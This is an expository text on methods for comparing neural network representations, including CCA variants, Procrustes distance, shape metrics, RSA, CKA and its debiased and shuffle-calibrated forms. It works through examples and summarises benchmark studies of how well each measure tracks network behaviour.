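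Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, compared brain scans of people looking at 1,000 images. They left out the two CCA variants they had used on artificial networks, because having so many measurement points in the brain relative to the number of images inflated the scores.

### SVCCA and PWCCA

Plain CCA counts every direction equally, including directions that contain only faint noise. *Singular vector CCA* (SVCCA), the method of Raghu and colleagues, first reduces each representation to the principal components that explain 99% of its variance, then applies CCA to those components and averages the correlations.

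Raghu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 50-dimensional representation A and two 200-dimensional ones, B and C. Both B and C contain all 50 directions of A, but the other 150 are noise in B and useful information in C. CCA gives the same result for A and B as for A and C. If the noise is small, the first step of SVCCA can distinguish the two cases, because it keeps about 50 directions of B and all 200 of C. The average correlation is still 1 in both cases, because there are only 50 pairs to average. The number of directions kept therefore matters as well as the score.

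In early work with SVCCA, restricting a 512-neuron layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 to its top 25 SVCCA directions preserved nearly all the accuracy. These directions were spread over many neurons, since keeping even 100 well-chosen neurons gave lower accuracy than keeping the top 20 directions. Layers near the input also reached their final form before later layers did. Raghu and colleagues therefore froze the early layers partway through training, which saved computation and improved accuracy on new images.

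SVCCA's 99% threshold could be a problem for language models with dominant directions. In the Qwen-2.5-7B layer that Delisle and Tan studied, a single direction passes the threshold, so SVCCA would compare only that direction.

*Projection-weighted CCA* (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but gives more weight to those that account for more of the first network's activity. Morcos and colleagues developed it after noticing that many canonical correlations kept changing long after a network's accuracy had levelled off. If hᵢ is the i-th canonical direction's list of values over the inputs, scaled to length 1, and zⱼ is the list for neuron j, the weight of ρᵢ is proportional to

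αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · zⱼ|.

In a simulation with 200 neurons, some carrying a shared signal and the rest weak noise, the plain average fell sharply as the share of signal neurons shrank. The weighted average stayed fairly stable, and SVCCA came in between.

Morcos and colleagues then trained two groups of five networks, one on correctly labelled images and the other on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. The early layers were about equally similar within each group. In the later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were much more similar to one another than the memorising networks were. The memorising networks were no more similar to one another than to the networks trained on correct labels.

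Wider networks were also more accurate and more alike. Across networks of different widths, test accuracy had a correlation of −0.96 with PWCCA distance. Morcos and colleagues suggest that this distance could predict accuracy without test data, but width may explain much of the correlation. In a separate comparison of 200 networks, PWCCA revealed five clusters that corresponded to the learning rates used in training.

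PWCCA takes its weights from only one of the networks, so the distance from X to Y can differ from the distance from Y to X. The weights also depend on individual neurons, so rotating a representation can change the score, as Kornblith and colleagues point out. PWCCA also does not solve the problem of too few inputs, because the correlations then all equal 1 and so does any weighted average of them.

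### Procrustes distance

A stricter approach is to rotate one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other, without stretching it. This is the *orthogonal Procrustes* problem:

d² = min ‖Y − XQ‖²,

where Q ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries. If one layer is narrower, we can add columns of zeros to it. The solution takes two steps:

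1. Expand the square into ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 Tr(YᵀXQ). Only the last term depends on Q, so we need to make the trace as large as possible.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition XᵀY = USVᵀ. The best choice is Q = UVᵀ, which makes the trace equal to the sum of the singular values.

In the last row of the table, ‖X‖² is 20, ‖Y‖² is 8 and the singular values are 8 and 4. So d² = 20 + 8 − 24 = 4, and the distance is 2. Dividing the sum of the singular values by ‖X‖·‖Y‖ gives a cosine that does not depend on overall scale. Here it is 12/√160 = 0.95, which corresponds to an angle of 18.4°.

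We can also restrict Q to permutations, which pair neurons one to one. Standard algorithms find the best pairing in time proportional to the cube of the number of neurons. *Soft matching* extends this to layers of different widths by letting a neuron divide its weight among several partners. When Wu and colleagues compared 35 vision models, soft matching separated families of models better than Procrustes, which did better than unrestricted linear prediction.

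Procrustes can be misleading when there are few inputs, because of distance concentration. In two unrelated sets of 100 standard Gaussian vectors with 4,096 entries, all pairs of points within a set are nearly the same distance apart. The two sets therefore have almost the same shape, and their cosine after the best rotation is about 0.99. Shuffling the rows of one network's table and repeating the alignment gives the score to expect when the inputs don't correspond.

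### Distances that support clustering

Clustering many networks works best with a true distance, which is the same in both directions and satisfies the triangle inequality, so two networks close to a third are also reasonably close to each other. One minus the mean canonical correlation can violate the triangle inequality. For example, if three layers have one neuron each, the correlations could be 0.87 between the first and second, 0.87 between the second and third, and 0.5 between the first and third. The distance between the first and third is then 0.5, which is greater than 0.26, the sum of the other two distances.

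Williams and colleagues fix this by taking the angle whose cosine is the mean correlation. The three distances become 30°, 30° and 60°, which satisfies the inequality. They prove that this works for a whole family of *shape metrics*, and the main argument is short:

1. Find the best alignment of Y with Z and the best alignment of Z with X.
2. Applying one after the other aligns Y with X. This may not be the best alignment, so the true distance from X to Y is at most the distance it gives.
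3. By the ordinary triangle inequality, that distance is at most the sum of the other two.

The proof requires that combining any two permitted alignments gives another permitted alignment, and that alignments preserve distances. Permutations and rotations meet both conditions, but stretching doesn't preserve distances. To ignore stretching, Williams and colleagues therefore whiten the representations before rotating them. A parameter α controls how much they whiten. Setting α = 1 gives the Procrustes angle, and α = 0 gives the CCA angle.

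Violations of the triangle inequality occur in practice. Williams and colleagues compared 48 regions of the mouse brain and found that a similar score without the angle correction broke the inequality for 17 of the 1,128 pairs. It also broke the inequality for about 10% of the pairs sampled from the first layer of networks in NAS-Bench-101, a large collection of image-network designs. Switching to the true distance changed how the brain regions clustered, although the two groupings were about 85% similar.

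A true distance also made it possible to place 2,000 of these networks as points in an ordinary space of about 20 dimensions, with little distortion. A network's position in that space helped predict its test accuracy, even when the position was based on only the first layer, which has the same design in every network.

### Representational similarity analysis

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, compares networks without aligning their neurons. For each network, we make a table of the dissimilarities between its representations of every pair of inputs. The RSA score is the correlation between the two tables, leaving out the diagonal. Centered kernel alignment, the subject of the next section, compares Gram matrices in a similar way.

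RSA inherits the choice of distance inside each network. For the inputs A = (3, 4), B = (6, 8) and C = (4, 3) from the first section, the dissimilarities between AB, AC and BC are:

| | AB | AC | BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 5 | 1.41 | 5.39 |
| 1 − cosine similarity | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The correlation between these two rows is −0.42, even though they describe the same network. Another common dissimilarity measure in RSA is one minus the Pearson correlation between two feature vectors. Pearson correlation subtracts each vector's average over its neurons. A rotation can change that average, so this version of RSA isn't strictly invariant to rotations.

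Concentration affects RSA differently from Procrustes. Two unrelated random clouds have an RSA score of about 0, because a correlation ignores the typical distance. But if two networks both contain the two classes described earlier in 4,096 dimensions, and their other variation is unrelated, their RSA score is still only about 0.002, even though a suitable projection would separate the classes well in either network.

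A high score can also be misleading. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, trained one image network normally on CIFAR-10 and others on copies in which a single coloured pixel marked each picture's category. The networks trained with the pixel relied on it entirely and did no better than chance without it. In one version, the researchers placed the pixels so that the distances between them matched the distances between categories in the normal network.

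On test images that contained these pixels, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the normal network's distances or when the test images lacked these pixels.

With the same trick, a network that relied on a small patch matched recordings from the visual cortex of macaques as well as a normal network did. To make the set-up more realistic, Dujmović and colleagues then placed the pixels by category alone, for example putting all living things closer to one another than to objects. The network still matched human brain responses as well as a normal network did. Many visual features, such as colour and texture, may follow the same hierarchy.

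The experiments show that a high RSA score is weak evidence that two systems use the same features. Testing on images that separate the possible features, as the pixel-free images did here, gives much better evidence. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments don't show that such confounds explain published similarities between networks and brains.

### Comparing curved surfaces

The measures so far compare where points lie in a layer's space. If the inputs vary along a smooth surface, we can instead compare how each network stretches that surface. Rolling up a flat sheet leaves all distances along the sheet unchanged, but the Procrustes distance between the sheet and the roll is large.

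Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, propose *metric similarity analysis* (MSA) for this purpose:

1. Describe each input by a few coordinates, such as two angles.
2. At each input, compute the matrix J of how fast each neuron changes with each coordinate. A small step v in the coordinates then has squared length vᵀGv in the layer, where G = JᵀJ.
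3. Compare the two networks' matrices by solving Gu = λG′u. The values of λ are the ratios of squared lengths in the two networks along certain directions. The local distance is 1 − √(λ_min/λ_max).
4. Average the local distance over the inputs.

If two networks stretch one direction equally but the first stretches the other direction twice as much, the values of λ are 1 and 4, and the local distance is 1 − √(1/4) = 0.5. Rotating or uniformly scaling either layer does not change this distance.

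Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino tested MSA on small networks that sort points in a square into classes. Networks that start with small random weights tend to learn features suited to the task ("rich" learning), while those that start with large weights stay close to their random starting point ("lazy" learning). The two kinds were almost identical by Procrustes and differed only slightly by CCA and RSA. MSA clearly separated them, because the rich networks had moved points towards the centres of their classes.

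In a memory task, RSA rated a trained recurrent network as equally similar to a trained and an untrained state-space model, another network design for processing sequences. MSA rated the recurrent network as more similar to the trained state-space model.

MSA ignores uniform scaling at each input separately, so it cannot detect that one network magnifies a region equally in all directions. With only one input coordinate, there is one value of λ, so the distance is always 0. MSA also ignores folding, which can matter to the next layer because a straight cut that separates two groups on a flat sheet may not separate them once the sheet is rolled up.

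MSA also requires that we can compute the network's rates of change and describe its inputs with a few known coordinates. For photographs, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino suggest using low-dimensional slices, such as those made by interpolating between a few images. RSA needs only the feature vectors for a sample of inputs, so it is much easier to apply to brain recordings.

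## What does centered kernel alignment measure?

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how closely two networks' centered Gram matrices match, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* explains that linear CKA is high when pairs of inputs with a large inner product in one network also have a large inner product in the other. A few directions of large variance usually determine most of the score. Two networks can therefore score 0.99 while sharing only one feature in a hundred, or close to 0 while computing the same function.

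### From two Gram matrices to one score

Kornblith and colleagues built the score on the *Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the same n inputs through both networks and compute a Gram matrix for each, K and L.
2. Centre both matrices, as in kernel PCA, to get K̃ and L̃.
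3. Multiply matching entries and add up the products: HSIC(K, L) = Σ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ / (n − 1)².
4. Remove the effect of overall scale: CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)).

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred kernel matrices, with each treated as a list of n² numbers. HSIC is a form of maximum mean discrepancy that compares real pairs of feature vectors, one from each network for the same input, with pairs matched at random.

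With a linear kernel and centred representations X and Y, the formula becomes

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Up to a constant, YᵀX holds the covariance of every neuron in one network with every neuron in the other. Comparing how the networks relate pairs of inputs thus gives the same number as adding up the squared covariances between their neurons. Statisticians have known this version since 1976 as the RV coefficient.

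We can compute CKA between the four centred vectors from the previous section, (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and a copy with half the spread along the diagonal. The first Gram matrix has four entries of ±8, four of ±2 and eight zeros. The second has ±2 in the same eight non-zero places. The products of matching entries add up to 4×16 + 4×4 = 80, and the squared entries to 272 and 32, so CKA is 80/√(272×32) = 0.86. The same pair had a Procrustes cosine of 0.95 and a mean canonical correlation of 1, so the change in spread lowers CKA the most of the three.

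Linear CKA stays the same when a representation is rotated, its neurons are reordered or all its values are scaled equally, but other invertible linear maps can change it. Published scores are not always comparable, because researchers use different kernels and HSIC estimators, and some report the angle (31° here) instead of the cosine. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that these variants give different values on the same data.

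### Matching the layers of separately trained networks

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple check. If we train the same design twice from different random starts, each layer of one network should be most similar to the layer in the same position in the other. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and ten Transformer encoders on translation, then counted how often each measure picked the right layer (in per cent):

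| Measure | Convolutional | Transformer, after attention or feed-forward step | Transformer, after residual addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1.4 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 10.6 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA (mean squared) | 15.1 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
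| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 × median distance | 80.6 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 × median distance | 99.3 | 93.6 | 90.0 |

People usually quote the first column. Random guessing among the nine convolutional layers would be right about 11% of the time, so most versions of CCA did little better than chance. HSIC without the final division scored only 22.2%, so normalising matters a great deal.

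In both Transformer columns, however, CCA did better than linear CKA. Differences in layer width are one likely reason. The first layers of the convolutional network produce 16,384 numbers per image. Even with all 50,000 training images, two unrelated layers of that width would have a mean squared canonical correlation of about 0.33, so CCA tends to favour wide layers whether or not they match. The Transformer layers, by contrast, all had the same width and were compared on 75,804 tokens. The test is therefore good evidence that CKA works on very wide layers of unequal size, but not that it does better than CCA in general.

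CKA also revealed a fault in networks that were too deep. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of a convolutional network eight times, more than half of the layers became very similar to the last one. Linear classifiers trained on each layer confirmed that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. The network reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for a version that repeated the layers only twice.

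### What the score weights

Principal components show what drives the score. Let λᵢ be the variance of X along its i-th component and uᵢ the list of the inputs' positions along that component, scaled to length 1. Define λ′ⱼ and u′ⱼ in the same way for Y. Then

linear CKA = Σ λᵢλ′ⱼ(uᵢ · u′ⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σλ′ⱼ²).

Mean squared canonical correlation has the same form without the variances.

Suppose each network has 100 uncorrelated directions, one with variance 100 and the other 99 with variance 1. Suppose also that any direction the two networks don't share is uncorrelated with everything in the other network.

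| What the networks share | Linear CKA | Mean squared canonical correlation | Procrustes cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the large direction | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Only the 99 small directions | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

CKA is 100²/(100² + 99) = 0.99 in the first row and 99/(100² + 99) = 0.01 in the second. CKA squares the variances, and CCA does not use them. Procrustes uses them unsquared, which gives 100/199 in the first row and 99/199 in the second.

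This weighting is right only if directions with more variance matter more. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the easy feature had about ten times the variance of the hard one, although the networks computed both equally well. If two such networks each represented each feature along its own direction, agreement on the easy feature would count about 100 times as much as agreement on the hard one. In the Qwen-2.5-7B layer where one component holds 99.7% of the variance, the other directions hardly affect CKA.

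Noise can hide a shared signal for the same reason. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) adds strong noise, spread over many neurons, to one of two otherwise identical representations. Linear CKA between them then can't exceed roughly √(k/n), where k is the number of dimensions in the signal and n is the number of inputs. For a ten-dimensional signal and 10,000 inputs, this limit is about 0.03.

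Duplicated neurons also change the weights. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) considers two networks that compute the same function from two uncorrelated features of equal variance. The first has M copies of one feature and one copy of the other, and the second has the reverse. Their linear CKA is 2M/(M² + 1), which is 0.20 for ten copies and 0.02 for a hundred, even though an invertible linear map turns either representation into the other.

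Preserving every input's neighbours doesn't guarantee a high score either. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that two representations can rank all their distances in the same order and still have a low CKA, if one set of distances is a sufficiently nonlinear function of the other.

### Does an RBF kernel add anything?

RBF CKA uses the same four steps with RBF Gram matrices. Kornblith and colleagues found that it gave similar results to linear CKA in most experiments, so they used the linear version by default, and nearly everyone followed them. In their Transformer experiments, however, the RBF kernel with σ = 0.4 matched 98.1% of layers after the residual addition, while the linear kernel matched 73.6%.

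In 2022 Alvarez proved in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit* that RBF CKA converges to linear CKA as the bandwidth grows, which explains much of the similarity between them. As in kernel PCA, a very wide kernel is almost linear in squared distance, so centring leaves approximately a multiple of the centred inner products. The normalisation in CKA cancels this multiple.

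As in kernel PCA, the discrepancy between Gaussian-kernel CKA and linear CKA shrinks as (ρ/σ)², where ρ is the largest distance between points and σ is the bandwidth, both in units of the median distance. If distances concentrate, ρ is close to 1, and a bandwidth only a few times the median gives nearly the same value as linear CKA. Outliers and well-separated clusters raise ρ, so the two measures can differ more at the same bandwidth.

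At the other extreme, a very small bandwidth turns every Gram matrix into the identity, and any two identity matrices have a CKA of 1. The four-point example shows both limits:

| σ / median distance | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 | Linear kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

An RBF kernel alone therefore does not show that two networks share nonlinear structure. Alvarez recommends a bandwidth below ρ, and the result should differ clearly from linear CKA on the same inputs. Even then, part of the difference may come from the Gram matrices approaching the identity. Shuffling the rows of one network's table gives a baseline for this effect, as it does for Procrustes.

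Small bandwidths also need more data. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA stabilized with 10,000 ImageNet images, but RBF CKA with σ = 0.2 needed 30,000.

### Moving a group of points

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed how to lower CKA without affecting what a network can do. Take a centred representation, leave a fraction f of the inputs in place and move the rest a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between the original and the altered copy approaches

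f/(1 − f) · ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² · √D.

Here m is the mean of the vectors that stayed, and E‖x‖² is the average squared length before the move. D is the *participation ratio*, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which estimates how many directions share the variance. The formula follows from the weighting described above. The gap between the two groups becomes by far the largest direction of variance, so the altered Gram matrix ends up reflecting only which inputs moved.

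The two classes in 4,096 dimensions have equal numbers of points and centres 4 units apart. As one class moves directly away from the other, the classes become easier to separate, but CKA with the original representation approaches about 0.06, a score that suggests almost nothing of the original is left.

Davari and colleagues tested this on 20,000 points from two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions. As they moved one cube away, linear CKA soon fell below 0.2, and so did RBF CKA at larger bandwidths. RBF CKA with σ at 0.2 times the median distance didn't change. This doesn't show robustness, because the original Gram matrix is practically the identity at that bandwidth, where a typical kernel value is e^(−12.5), or about 4 in a million.

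They then used real features from the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. Moving one class without crossing the boundaries between classes drove CKA towards zero, while a single linear classifier still labelled over 90% of both the original and the altered features correctly. Moving one image out of 10,000 had the same effect, but the image had to move much further.

Outliers like this occur in practice. Davari and colleagues report that Nguyen and colleagues (2022) traced the high CKA between the later layers of very large networks to a few dominant inputs. The first token in many language models could have the same effect. If its vector is 1,000 times as long as the others in both models, CKA will be close to 1 regardless of the other tokens' vectors.

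In another experiment, Davari and colleagues trained a network further to give its layers a chosen pattern of CKA scores while keeping its outputs the same. Accuracy was 85.9% in the original network, 85.5% after they made all the layers similar to one another, and 85.4% after they made them all dissimilar. They could also make the grid of scores look like a Christmas tree or a carrot. In the network with similar layers, training had moved part of one class far from everything else, although the objective didn't specify how to change the scores.

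This shows that what a network computes doesn't determine CKA, but not that ordinary training produces such misleading patterns. Davari and colleagues say that they may never arise in many applications. A class moving far away is also arguably a real change, and Kornblith and colleagues chose CKA partly because it responds to stretching.

Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures, including Procrustes. This is sensible in general, but Procrustes doesn't solve this problem. In the two-class example, its cosine falls to 0.03, which is lower than CKA. CCA is less affected because the move leaves every direction perpendicular to it unchanged, so with enough inputs all but one of the canonical correlations stay at 1.

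Other fixes depend on whether whole classes or a single point moved. If whole classes moved, we can compute CKA separately within each class and average the results, because centring then cancels the move. Kornblith and colleagues tried this on ordinary networks and got similar results to CKA on all the images, which suggests that distances between classes were not driving their scores. For a single outlier, an RBF kernel should help, because its values can't fall below zero however far the point moves. Correcting CKA for small samples doesn't help, because the limit holds for any number of inputs. That correction addresses a separate problem, which *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) illustrates with unrelated random features that score 0.976.

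### CKA and Procrustes near a score of 1

Procrustes rotates neurons, but Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) proved in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that the Procrustes cosine can also be calculated from just the two centred Gram matrices that CKA compares. The two scores differ in that Procrustes adds up the singular values of YᵀX, while CKA adds up their squares. Harvey and colleagues found the relation between the scores "rather loose", as the 100-direction example also suggests.

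Very close to 1, however, a high CKA does guarantee a good alignment. Yamins and Nayebi prove this for linear CKA in three steps:

1. Rescale one network so that both centred Gram matrices have the same length, and use that length as the unit. If CKA is c, the squared distance between the matrices is 2(1 − c).
2. Let r be the rank of the difference between the matrices, which is at most the total number of neurons in the two layers. The absolute eigenvalues of the difference then add up to at most √r times the distance, or √(2r(1 − c)).
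3. By a result called the Powers–Størmer inequality, the squared error after the best rotation is no larger than that sum.

The error is therefore at most √(2r(1 − c)/D) of the second network's total squared length, where D is that network's participation ratio. For the networks that share only the large direction, r is 198 and D is 3.9. The bound and the actual error are both 0.995, so a CKA of 0.99 guarantees almost nothing here. For two layers of 512 neurons with a participation ratio of 20, CKA would have to be about 0.9999 to guarantee an error below 10%. The guarantee improves faster as CKA approaches 1 if the rank is fixed and none of the non-zero variances is tiny.

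A CKA this high also means that a linear map can predict one network's features accurately from the other's. Accurate prediction doesn't imply a high CKA, since a linear map perfectly predicts the features of either network with ten duplicated neurons from the other's, yet their CKA is 0.20. A high RBF CKA doesn't guarantee accurate linear prediction, because it can reach 1 just from too small a bandwidth.

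## How far can similarity scores be trusted?

A raw similarity score means little until we know what unrelated networks would score. With wide layers and few inputs, unrelated networks can reach a CKA of 0.8. Once we correct for chance, the common measures track large differences in what networks can do but miss many subtler ones. No single measure is best in every test, so the debate over whether large networks are converging on one representation depends heavily on which measure is used.

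### A score of 0.8 with nothing shared

Take two unrelated sets of n standard Gaussian vectors with d entries each. Linear CKA compares their Gram matrices, and we can estimate its parts as follows:

1. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of a vector, which is close to d. Each matrix has n of them.
2. Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two independent vectors, with mean 0 and variance d. Each matrix has about n² of them.
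3. If we multiply matching entries of the two matrices and add up the products, the diagonals contribute nd² and the rest averages zero.
4. If we do the same with one matrix and itself, the diagonal contributes nd² and the rest n²d.

CKA is therefore about

nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d).

With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, the spurious similarity score is 0.80. It falls to 0.29 with 10,000 inputs and 0.04 with 100,000. The spurious agreement comes entirely from the diagonals of the similarity matrices, because every vector is similar to itself in both networks.

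If the layers have different widths d₁ and d₂, the chance score for n inputs is roughly 1/√((1 + n/d₁)(1 + n/d₂)). Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) tested this in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, using 1,024 inputs. They kept one random matrix at 1,024 features and widened the other from 10 to 250,000. By the formula, this widening alone raises CKA from 0.07 to 0.71.

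Real layers usually have a lower chance score because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. The same derivation works if we replace d with the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions share the variance. A layer with 4,096 neurons and a participation ratio of 50 would have a chance score of about 0.05 with 1,000 inputs. But the participation ratio differs between layers, and two raw scores may differ only for that reason.

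### Debiased CKA

The debiased version of CKA leaves out the diagonal:

1. Set the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero.
2. From every other entry, subtract its row total and its column total, each divided by n − 2. Then add the total of the whole matrix divided by (n − 1)(n − 2). This replaces the usual centring.
3. Multiply matching entries, add up the products and normalise as in ordinary CKA.

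Unrelated data now score about zero on average, and individual scores can be slightly negative.

Murphy and colleagues show the difference this makes with brain data. They compared the layers of two image networks with brain scans of three people who had looked at pictures of 720 kinds of object. Shuffling the scans so that they no longer matched the pictures hardly lowered ordinary CKA. Debiased CKA was small but positive for the matched scans and zero for the shuffled ones. Only the debiased score recovered the known pattern in which early visual areas resemble early layers and later areas resemble later layers. For recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, debiased CKA detected no similarity, while ordinary CKA gave the same positive scores with and without shuffling.

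Debiased CKA can also be too low when researchers record only some of the neurons, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. If both populations have participation ratio γ and researchers record Q neurons from each, the expected score is roughly the true CKA divided by 1 + (γ − 1)/Q. With γ = 300 and Q = 200, two perfectly aligned populations would score about 0.40.

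Murphy and colleagues suggested that debiasing removes the dependence on the number of features. Chun and colleagues reply that this holds only when the true similarity is zero. Their own estimator also leaves out terms in which a neuron appears twice. In monkeys, they compared two separate sets of electrodes from one brain region, which should score about 1. Their estimator scored close to 1 even with few electrodes, while the standard ones scored well below it. Recording only some of the neurons matters less as a problem for artificial networks, where we can usually record all of them.

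### Calibrating any score by shuffling

Debiasing formulas are specific to CKA. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić describe a correction that works for any measure:

1. Compute the score s for the real data.
2. Shuffle the rows of one network's table, so that inputs no longer match, and compute the score again. Repeat this, for example, 200 times.
3. Find the threshold τ that only 5% of all these scores exceed.
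4. If the highest possible score is 1, report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

Suppose one pair of layers scores 0.85 with a threshold of 0.81, and another scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.06. Their calibrated scores are 0.21 and 0.26, so the pair with the much lower raw score has the higher calibrated score. If the networks are unrelated, the calibrated score exceeds zero at most 5% of the time. This guarantee holds only if we can shuffle the inputs freely, so we can't, for instance, treat frames from the same video as separate inputs.

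Shuffling can also correct for the inflation that arises when researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, as they often do. Two networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs of layers. If the chance scores were independent and Gaussian, the best of 768 would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.0 for the best of four. Scores of neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real inflation is smaller, but deeper networks still tend to get higher best scores by chance.

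The remedy is to apply each shuffle to all layers at once, take the best score for that shuffle, and set the threshold from these best scores. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then picking the best score does not work. In simulations with unrelated networks of 2 to 128 layers, it still gave higher scores to deeper networks.

### Do scores track what a network can do?

Even when a similarity score is well above chance, the measure may be sensitive to the wrong changes. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argue in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that a measure should be sensitive to changes that affect a network's abilities and not to those that don't.

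The first test compared BERT models trained from different random starts, which should be similar. PWCCA put layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own model. CKA did much better; it could distinguish layer 7 of the other model from layers 4 and 10 of the same model. Procrustes could make this distinction only for layers four or five steps apart.

CKA did worst in the next test. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until the distance from the original exceeded the usual distance between two models trained from different random starts. They also trained a linear classifier on the remaining components to tell whether film reviews were positive. It was 80% accurate with all components, and guessing would give 50%.

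| Measure | Components deleted before the change stood out | Accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

This is what we would expect from a score that squares the variances.

For a broader test, Ding and colleagues assembled collections of representations and took the one with the highest accuracy in each as a reference. They then checked whether representations further from the reference also differed more in accuracy. The table gives rank correlations:

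| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's random start and layer | Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Random start and deleted components | Film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random start of fine-tuning only | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random starts of both training stages | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Random starts of both training stages | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
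| Random start of an image network | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

All three measures track the large differences between layers. The third row is more surprising, because distances computed from ordinary sentences partly predicted accuracy on sentences designed to mislead the model. That accuracy varied from 0% to nearly 60%. In the last three rows, where accuracy probably varied less, the scores were of little use.

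Ding and colleagues favour Procrustes because its score was never far below the best. Its overall advantage is small, though. It averaged 0.58 across all the language tests, compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA, and it matched CKA on images.

### The best measure depends on the test

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 similarity measures on 14 kinds of neural network and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Two of its six tests check whether similarity scores track differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether a measure can group networks by how they were trained, where the training varied in the number of random labels, the reliability of a planted shortcut, or the amount of artificial alteration to the inputs. The last checks whether similarity falls as layers get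 further apart.

The table shows some results for BERT and the image network ResNet-18. *Jaccard similarity* takes the lists of each input's nearest neighbours in the two networks and divides the number of neighbours in both lists by the number in at least one. Higher is better in every row, and the best possible value is 1.

| Test | CKA | Procrustes | RSA | SVCCA | PWCCA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
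| Differences in accuracy, BERT | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.23 | −0.08 | −0.33 | 0.17 |
| Differences in predictions, BERT | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | −0.32 | 0.54 |
| Differences in predictions, ResNet-18 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Planted shortcut, BERT | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Planted shortcut, ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Order of layers, ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

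Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity was best for images, and neighbour-based measures in general did well on graphs. Procrustes consistently ranked in the top half.

Preparing the data differently can matter as much as changing the measure. Klabunde and colleagues tested two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they first scale each representation to the same overall size. Removing the scaling raised the score for identifying how many labels were random from 0.49 to 0.86 in BERT. But in one graph network, it lowered the correlation between Procrustes scores and differences in predictions from 0.63 to −0.18.

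These tests assume that networks trained in different ways have different representations. That assumption may be wrong, in which case a measure that correctly reported similar representations would lose points. The researchers checked that the networks behaved as intended, but acknowledge that they could not fully control what the networks learned. They also tested mainly the last layer before the output.

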